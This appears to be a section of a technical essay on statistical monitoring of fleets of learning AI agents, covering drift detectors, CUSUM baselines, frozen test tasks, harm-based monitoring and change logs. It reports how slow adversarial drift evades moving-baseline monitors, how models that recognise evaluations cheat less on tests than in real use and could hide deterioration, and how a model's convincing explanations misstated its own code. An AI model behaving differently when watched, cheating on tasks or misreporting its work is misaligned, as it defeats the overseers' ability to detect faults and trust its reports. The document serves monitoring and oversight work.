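A windowed baseline rises and falls with the agents' failure rate. The company would prefer one that falls when the agents improve but doesn't rise when they get worse. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) describes such a baseline for programs that learn from a stream of examples. It relies on a result from learning theory that a learning algorithm's error rate should fall as it sees more examples, as long as they come from a stationary distribution. A significant rise in the error rate therefore suggests that the distribution has changed.

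After the i-th example, the rule calculates the error rate p over all examples so far and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores both values as p_min and s_min whenever p + s reaches a new low. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares a change at p_min + 3s_min. The program then discards its old model, trains a new one on the examples since the warning, and restarts the calculation.

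A daily chart can use the same idea. Once the fleet has settled at 5.5%, the user stores that level and its daily standard error of 1.14 percentage points, which sets the upper limit at 5.5 + 3 × 1.14 = 8.9%. About 77% of days would be above this limit after the relapse to 10% that the January chart missed.

A 30-day window would also catch this relapse if the fleet had been at 5.5% for a month. But after 30 days at 10%, the window's baseline would be 10%, while the stored level would still give alarms. In a slower relapse, where the failure rate climbs back by 0.15 points a day, the window's limit climbs with it. The stored limit stays at 8.9%, and the fleet's average crosses it after 23 days.

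The original rule reacts more slowly than the daily version because it averages over all tasks since the last restart. Suppose the fleet's rate falls from 10% to 5.5% over 30 days and stays there for another 30. The average over the 60 days is 6.6%, and if the rate then suddenly returned to 10%, the rule would signal a change on about the seventh day after the return.

The best level so far may be partly due to luck. If the user stored the best single day, after 100 days an unchanged fleet with a 10% failure rate would typically have a best day of about 6.2%. The limit would then be 9.9%, and more than half of all days would exceed it. Storing the best 30-day average greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it.

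The original rule has the same weakness at the start. If the true failure rate is 10%, the fleet has about a 2% chance of failing only four of its first 100 tasks. In that case p_min is 4%, s_min is 2% and the limit is 9.9%. As more results arrive, the average rises to 10% and the rule signals a change, even though the true rate has stayed the same.

The assumption that errors decrease in a stable world may also not hold. When the company gives its agents harder work, the failure rate rises above its earlier recorded level even if the agents are as good as ever. Restarting the rule after an alarm suits a program that retrains itself, but if a company restarts it without repairing the fault, the degraded fleet's failure rate becomes the new baseline.

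In the experiments by Gama and colleagues, restarting often helped a great deal. On one artificial data set with sudden changes, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 49% to 2%. With a perceptron, a much simpler learner, the gains were small, and on some data sets the error rose slightly. These results show how much discarding outdated examples helped, but they don't measure the accuracy of the alarms. The rule gave no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time, but one data set is weak evidence of how often false alarms occur.

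Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, object that most detectors of this kind give the user no control over false alarms. If false alarms come about once in 100 observations, five alarms in 500 observations may all be false. In their tests, another detector averaged 600 observations between false alarms (its ARL0) on one data set, but only 285 on another with the same settings.

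Their alternative compares the overall error rate since the last restart with a moving average of recent errors that gives the newest a weight of 0.2. It recalculates the limit multiplier as the estimated error rate changes, to keep the ARL0 constant. Users should check the published formulas for this multiplier, because at an error rate of 10% they give 3.4 for an ARL0 of 400 but only 1.9 for an ARL0 of 1,000, although rarer false alarms require wider limits.

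This detector's baseline also lags when agents learn. After the 30 days of learning, the overall error rate is 7.7%, so a return from 5.5% to 10% looks like a rise of 2.3 points instead of 4.5. The detector does control false alarms when the error rate is stable, which the best-so-far rule doesn't, because its baseline stays at the fleet's best past error rate.

### Charting forecast errors

A company that knows roughly how its agents learn can fit a curve to their expected improvement, use it as the baseline, and chart each day's departure from it. Continued learning then counts as normal, and the chart can detect when learning stops.

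For the fleet whose failure rate closes half of the remaining gap to 5.5% every two weeks, the forecast for day t is

5.5% + 4.5% × 2^(−t/14).

On day 14 the forecast is 7.75%. If the agents' memory store fills up that day, they stop learning and the failure rate stays at 7.75%. A chart with the January baseline shows only an improvement, and a chart with a trailing-window baseline shows the rate leveling off. The forecast continues to fall, to 6.6% on day 28 and 6.2% on day 38. A CUSUM of the forecast errors, each divided by the binomial sigma for that day's forecast, passes 5 about 20 days after the agents stop learning.

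The hard part is finding the curve, because two weeks of data cannot determine its shape. A straight line from 10% to 7.75% stays within 0.2 percentage points of the halving curve over those 14 days, far less than the daily scatter. By day 42, however, the curve predicts 6.1% and the line 3.25%. A company that chose the line would find its healthy fleet more than three sigma above the forecast.

Learning curves from earlier fleets or model releases are better evidence, as long as the new agents learn in the same way. Using them also leaves the new fleet's own data free for setting the control limits.

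A wrong forecast can cause false alarms or hide a real decline. Suppose the gap between the new fleet's failure rate and its eventual level of 5.5% halves every four weeks, not every two as forecast. The CUSUM gives an alarm after about four weeks, when the failure rate is 1.1 points above the forecast, even though the fleet will still reach 5.5%. If the forecast instead levels off at 7% and the agents reach 5.5%, their failure rate can later rise back to 7% without an alarm.

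A forecast that corrects itself avoids these lasting errors, but it also adapts to faults. Box's model of a wandering process implies a forecast that moves a fraction λ of the way towards each new result. After a one-sigma shift with λ = 0.2, the average forecast errors are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 gains 0.5, 0.3, 0.14 and 0.01 from the first four. It therefore peaks at about 0.95 before falling, whereas it reached 4 with the 30-day window.

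### Monitoring the conditional distribution

A forecast of the average describes only part of the next observation's distribution. In June 2026, Xie proposed a more general target for monitoring language models, which is the conditional distribution of a score given everything that has happened so far. The user reduces each interaction (a prompt, a response and any feedback) to a score for some property, such as reliability or safety. Xie suggests that a change in this conditional distribution may be more relevant than a switch from one fixed distribution to another.

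With an updated baseline, the failure rate can change, but the rule that gives the conditional distribution of new results from past ones has to stay constant. The fleet's failure rate can fall every week under the same rule if past results predict the fall. An alarm means that the rule has changed, for example because the agents have stopped benefiting from experience.

One way to chart scores against an updated baseline is to forecast a full distribution for each day and find the actual result's percentile in it. If the forecasts are right and the scores are continuous, the percentiles are independent and uniformly distributed, even when the scores are neither independent nor stationary. The user can convert the percentiles to standard normal values, so that the 98th percentile becomes 2.05, and plot those on a Shewhart or CUSUM chart. Quesenberry's Q values are a special case in which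 the forecast assumes a constant mean and spread.

The percentiles are only as accurate as the forecast distribution, and even a correct forecast can hide a persistent fault. Suppose half of any excess in failures usually carries over to the next day, and an agent stores a wrong account number on Monday, causing ten extra failures that day. The forecast for Tuesday then includes five extra failures. If five occur, the chart shows nothing unusual, although the wrong number is still in the agent's memory.

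Xie offers a framework but reports no experiments, so it is not known how well anyone could estimate such a distribution for a working fleet. After an alarm, the operator could recalibrate the system, switch to a fallback, ask people to review the results or suspend a feature. Xie adds that guarantees from before a change may no longer hold and may need rebuilding for the new conditions. Rebuilding them also requires someone to decide that those conditions are acceptable.

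## Telling learning from deterioration

Helm and colleagues argue that a monitor with a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while one with a moving baseline misses slow harmful change. They conjecture that no monitor avoids both problems.

They define two requirements for a monitor. "Adaptivity" means that false alarms do not become more frequent when agents respond to a real change in their environment. "Security" means that the monitor detects adversarial drift, which is gradual change that someone causes on purpose. They prove, under several assumptions, that hostile agents can shift a population's behaviour so slowly that a chart with a moving baseline gives hardly more alarms than usual.

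### The argument behind the trade-off

The reasoning does not depend on the details of any chart. It has three premises:

1. The monitor sees only the charted statistic.
2. Learning and harm can move that statistic in the same way.
3. Whether the chart gives an alarm depends only on the path of the statistic.

The alarm therefore cannot separate learning from harm. Suppose a supplier changes banks, and one company's agents learn the new account number from a letter. At another company, a fraudster sends a false letter, and the agents learn the fraudster's number. In both fleets, the answer to "Which account do we pay?" changes, and the new answer spreads through the shared notes at the same pace. A chart of the agents' answers moves almost the same way in both. With a fixed baseline, it may well give an alarm at both companies, and with a moving baseline, it may give an alarm at neither.

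If the two paths have exactly the same probability distribution, any alarm rule that catches the harm 90% of the time also flags the learning 90% of the time. If the distributions are merely similar, the two alarm probabilities can differ by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For n independent, normally distributed results whose means differ by d sigma each day, this distance is

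2Φ(d√n/2) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If learning and harm differ by a tenth of a sigma a day, the distance is 0.13 after ten days and 0.38 after 100. No rule, however clever, can then be more than 13 percentage points likelier to flag the harm than the learning within ten days.

The argument is valid, so a way out has to break one of the premises.

The first premise is the company's choice. Helm and colleagues observe only questions and answers, but note that a monitor with access to reasoning traces, tool calls or memory writes might detect harmful drift earlier. They expect the trade-off to remain but call this an open question. In the bank example, a record of which letter each agent read would help a great deal. But such access may be getting less useful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on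 the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release. They find that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the statistic. It is plausible for positions calculated from embeddings, where no direction means "better". Helm and colleagues point out that such a position may move because of harmful agents or because ordinary agents are adapting. On a chart of correctly graded failures, learning normally moves the points down and deterioration moves them up. Harder tasks can still look like deterioration, though, and if the grader is careless, agents that learn to satisfy it can look as if they have improved.

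The third premise fails if the alarm rule uses anything other than the charted path, such as the difficulty of the day's tasks or a record of what engineers changed. Engineers also bring in outside information when they investigate an alarm, but only after the chart has raised it.

### What Helm and colleagues prove

They present the trade-off as a theorem with four parts: moving baselines are adaptive but not secure, and fixed baselines are secure but not adaptive. They prove only that moving baselines are not secure and that fixed baselines are not adaptive.

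Fixed baselines do not always catch harm, although the paper asserts that they do. A fixed chart can react to harm only if the harm moves the statistic away from the old baseline, and the fleet's relapse from 5.5% to 10% moved it back towards that baseline. The paper also does not prove that moving baselines tolerate learning. A CUSUM with a 30-day window gave an alarm about every five days during steady improvement.

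The proof that fixed baselines fail when agents learn needs a small correction. Its conclusion is that a legitimate shift larger than the control limits triggers an alarm with a probability approaching 1 as the Phase I sample grows. But if a normally distributed statistic shifts by 3.5 sigma, a single point falls outside three-sigma limits only 69% of the time, however large the Phase I sample is. If the shift lasts and the points are independent, the chance of at least one alarm reaches 99% after four points, so the conclusion holds for a lasting shift but not for each point.

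The theorem also requires independent results from a fixed distribution, and Helm and colleagues admit that their own simulation does not produce them. They expect the theorem to extend to processes whose dependence fades with time, but do not prove this. They also assume how strongly harmful behaviour moves the chart rather than deriving it from the simulated agents.

The general conjecture is unproved, and whether it is true depends on what counts as a monitor. A monitor that can phone the supplier and ask for the account number can tell the two letters apart. No monitor can catch harm that leaves no trace in anything it observes. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and the practical problem is to work out which extra information would separate learning from harm and how hard it is to get.

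### Tasks whose right answers never change

A company can keep a fixed set of tasks whose right answers don't change, give them to the agents regularly and chart the failures against a fixed baseline. Learning may change how the agents do these tasks, but it should not make them fail more often. A rise in failures is therefore much harder to explain as legitimate adaptation than a change in wording or in the order of tool calls.

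In the five-agent simulation, agents that kept adapting were still almost always right on the permanent questions, so a fixed chart of accuracy on those questions would probably have given few false alarms.

Repeating the same tasks also reduces day-to-day variation. Suppose the frozen set has 100 tasks. The fleet never fails 90 of them and fails each of the other ten half the time, which makes five failures on an average day. The standard deviation is √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.58 failures, rather than the 2.18 that the binomial formula gives for 100 identical tasks, because only ten of the results vary. The upper limit is then 9.7 failures, and if the tasks are independent, an unchanged fleet exceeds it about once in 1,000 days. If a faulty note makes five of the reliable tasks fail every time, the chart has a 62% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

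Frozen tasks have narrow coverage. They cannot show whether agents keep up with a changing world, and the agents with static memory that answered four out of five changing questions wrongly would have passed. Agents that remember the frozen tasks may also improve only on those tasks. If a company has moved its fleet from invoices to contracts, it may not mind the agents losing some skill at old invoices, but the chart will still give an alarm.

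### When a model suspects a test

A frozen task is a test, and current models can often detect tests and may behave differently in them. A constant difference between test and live behaviour does little harm to a chart, since the chart is only meant to detect changes. But the chart can mislead if the difference changes, for example because a new version of the model is better at recognising tests.

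Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. OpenAI has begun to track this gap directly, and a company could do the same by charting it.

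*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another experiment, which gave two versions of an Anthropic model a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
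| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the upgrade seems to cut cheating by 23 percentage points, and with the line by 46. The improvement a chart shows would therefore depend on whether the models took the frozen tasks for a test. Recognising the test could even hide a deterioration. Suppose a fleet's live cheating rate rises from 20% to 34%, but the agents now recognise 52% of the frozen tasks and cheat on only 7% of those. The chart would stay at 20%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

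Suspicion of being tested does seem to change from one model to the next. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its own models, in which it uses interpretability tools to look for internal signs that a model thinks it is in a test. Anthropic linked these signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction, which a user of frozen tasks needs to know.

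Hiding the frozen tasks among similar live ones makes them harder to recognise. But each frozen task becomes recognisable as the agents store it, so the company must then replace these tasks more often, and every replacement changes the baseline a little.

### Charting harm instead of change

Another approach is to chart the consequences of behaviour instead of the behaviour itself, and to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises a model's error rate or another loss by more than a stated tolerance, and benign otherwise.

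The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the average loss in the reference data. As new results arrive, it updates a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment. It gives an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The lower bound is simultaneously valid at all times, so the user can check it after every task. If the loss stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses. This guarantee is stronger than an ARL0, under which a false alarm eventually occurs.

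One experiment tested a neural network on distorted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points for its error rate. Of the distortions tested, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a person. How large a change looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms the network's performance.

The tolerance can also be an absolute limit, such as an accuracy of 80%. Suppose the company sets the fleet's limit at a 12% failure rate. New wording or a new order of tool calls then causes no alarm as long as the work is right. Because the limit doesn't shift as performance deteriorates, a slow rise to 15% will cross it no matter how many months it takes. This chart therefore avoids the trade-off for harm that shows up in the failure rate.

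But the 12% limit also ignores a slide from 5.5% to 10%, which adds 18 failures a day, or about 6,600 a year. A tolerance, which quality engineers would recognise as a specification, shows whether performance is unacceptable but not whether it has changed. A company could catch the slide by setting the limit at 7.5%, two points above the new level, but it must then decide when an improvement is permanent enough to justify a tighter limit, which is the baseline problem again.

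Averaging over the whole period since deployment also makes the method slow. Suppose the fleet has run at 5.5% for 100 days when its failure rate jumps to 20%. The average then takes another 81 days to pass 12%. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then weakens to an ARL0 of at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, a 2023 paper on the same problem, finds that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

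### Late and missing labels

To chart losses, someone has to check whether each result was right. If the company grades all 400 tasks a day and the failure rate jumps to 15%, a likelihood-ratio CUSUM comparing 15% with the 12% limit rises by about 1.6 a day. With a threshold of ln 370, or 5.9, it gives an alarm after roughly four days. If the company can grade only 40 tasks a day, the alarm takes about 37 days.

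If wrong payments are discovered only when clients dispute them a month later, the alarm is delayed by another month. In that month, a fleet whose failure rate has gone from 5.5% to 15% makes about 1,140 extra mistakes. Missing labels are worse than late ones, because they may not be missing at random. If half the clients stop reporting errors, the failure rate on the chart falls by half.

Labels are scarce in medicine as well. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose two tests. The first checks for any change in the data, and some versions need no labels. If it detects a change, the second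 checks whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. This saves labels, but the first test can miss a fault that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also addresses the shortage of labels, using prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of true labels with a model's guesses for the rest.

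The labels must also be based on the work itself rather than the agent's account of it. When peralice's grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. Closer inspection showed that the numbers the model described differed from those in its code.

### Adjusting for harder work

Harder tasks can also raise the failure rate above a tolerance. The risk-adjusted CUSUM, which Steiner and colleagues proposed in 2000 for monitoring surgeons, accounts for this by scoring each case against its own predicted risk.

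Let p be the predicted probability that a task fails, and let the chart look for a multiplication of the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), by a factor R. After such a change, the probability of failure is Rp/(1 + (R − 1)p). Dividing the new probability of each outcome by the old one and taking logarithms gives the update

C = max(0, previous C + y ln R − ln(1 + (R − 1)p)),

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With R = 2, every failure adds 0.69. Each invoice, with a predicted risk of 6%, subtracts ln 1.06, or 0.06, and each contract, with a risk of 26%, subtracts ln 1.26, or 0.23.

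Suppose the fleet has 56 failures in a day. If the day's work was 240 invoices and 160 contracts, 56 is the number expected from the risks. The day's scores add up to −12.1, and the running total stays near zero. With the old mix of 320 invoices and 80 contracts, the scores for the same 56 failures add up to +1.7, and the running total starts to climb.

As with the EuroSCORE, the predicted risks become too high if the agents learn, and the chart will then overlook a relapse.

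*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the adjustment automatically when the inputs change. It runs two monitors. The first tracks only the inputs, which for the fleet are the tasks. The second measures how unusual each outcome is compared with reference cases. When the first detects a change in the inputs, the second starts to give more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. If contracts go from 20% to 40% of the work, each reference contract counts double and each invoice counts three quarters.

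Both monitors gather evidence by betting. The system converts each new case into a p-value by ranking it among the reference cases. A bet on small p-values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 raises it by 45% and one of 0.95 cuts it by 45%. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would increase the stake more than a hundredfold. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the stake stays the same on average and the probability that it ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%.

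Together, the monitors suggest a cause:

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Quiet | A mild change in the inputs, already allowed for |
| Signals | Signals | Inputs too different from the reference cases |
| Quiet | Signals | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More young adults among the patients would be a mild change, and much older patients would be an extreme one. A new strain that is severe in children would change the relation between age and risk.

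On three data sets, WATCH detected changed relations three to five times faster than the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. This advantage mostly disappeared when both methods restarted after a fixed average time. The delays for WATCH and the sequential test were then, respectively, 102 and 111 observations on medical spending data, 156 and 154 on bicycle rentals, and 143 and 193 on superconductors.

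The last row of the table is hard to interpret for agents that learn. WATCH monitors a fixed model, so a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes means that the world has changed. When agents get better at contracts, that relation also changes, and WATCH gives the same diagnosis as when they get worse. The user has to check the failure rate to tell which has happened.

A correction to the paper added an assumption that the guarantee needs but the first versions left out. Each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say that the omission does not affect their experiments. But an agent with a memory may well do better on a contract just after handling a similar one than it would a month later, in which case its results depend on the order.

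### When people correct the agents' work

Companies act on what they see, and their actions change the outcomes on the chart. Suppose reviewers check the 100 riskiest of the fleet's 400 daily tasks before delivery. The agents fail 40 of the 400, and the reviewers correct the 20 failures among the tasks they check. Clients receive the other 20, a rate of 5%. Suppose the agents then deteriorate and fail 60 tasks a day, and the company extends the review to 200 tasks, which include 40 of the failures. Clients still receive 20 faulty results, so a chart of delivered work shows no change, although the agents' own failure rate has risen from 10% to 15%.

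The remedy is to save each agent's answer before anyone corrects it and to chart the failures in these saved answers. This does not work when someone steps in earlier, for instance by blocking a payment or taking over a half-finished task, because nobody then learns how the agent would have finished.

The company could leave a random tenth of the risky tasks alone and count each failure among them ten times. With 100 risky tasks a day, this gives the right failure rate on average, but the standard deviation of the estimated daily total rises from about 6 failures to 13, and about two faulty results a day reach clients. That may be acceptable for office work but probably not for payments or patient care, where the company has to accept that its chart describes the agents and their reviewers together.

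### Updating only for a known reason

The last approach changes the rule for updating the baseline. The company keeps a log of everything it does to the fleet, such as model releases, new tools and edits to the instructions. After an alarm, an engineer looks for an entry that explains the change. If there is one, and a check of the work finds no harm, the company estimates a new baseline from the results since that entry. Otherwise, it keeps the old baseline.

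Changing the baseline only when the company approves a new level uses information that the charted failure rates do not contain. Suppose a new model arrives on 1 March, the failure rate falls to 5.5%, and the company approves the new level. On 20 April, the rate returns to 10%, with no logged change to explain it. A moving-window baseline would adjust to the higher rate within weeks, but this baseline stays at 5.5%, and the alarms continue until someone finds the faulty note that caused the relapse.

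Xie lists the model version, the source of retrieved documents and the user population among the conditions that a system's calibration may have to account for. With a log, the company can account for them by keeping a separate baseline for each configuration and reusing an old baseline if it reverses a change.

Frequent changes make the method less reliable. If the company changes something once a week and accepts any change logged in the three days before an alarm as the explanation, an alarm unrelated to any change still has about a 43% chance of being attributed to one. A week is also too short to estimate a baseline, since the mean of seven days of data has a typical error of 0.38 sigma.

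Gradual learning is hard to record in a log, because the agents may write thousands of notes a day and no single note accounts for a fall in the failure rate. The company could hold new notes back and release them in weekly batches, logging each batch and testing it on frozen tasks, but the agents would then learn more slowly.

Knowing what caused a change doesn't show that the change is good. Suppose the March release reduces failures on invoices but also makes the agents more careless with confidential files. An engineer can use the log to trace both effects to the release, but if she checks only the invoices, she will approve a baseline that includes the careless handling of files.
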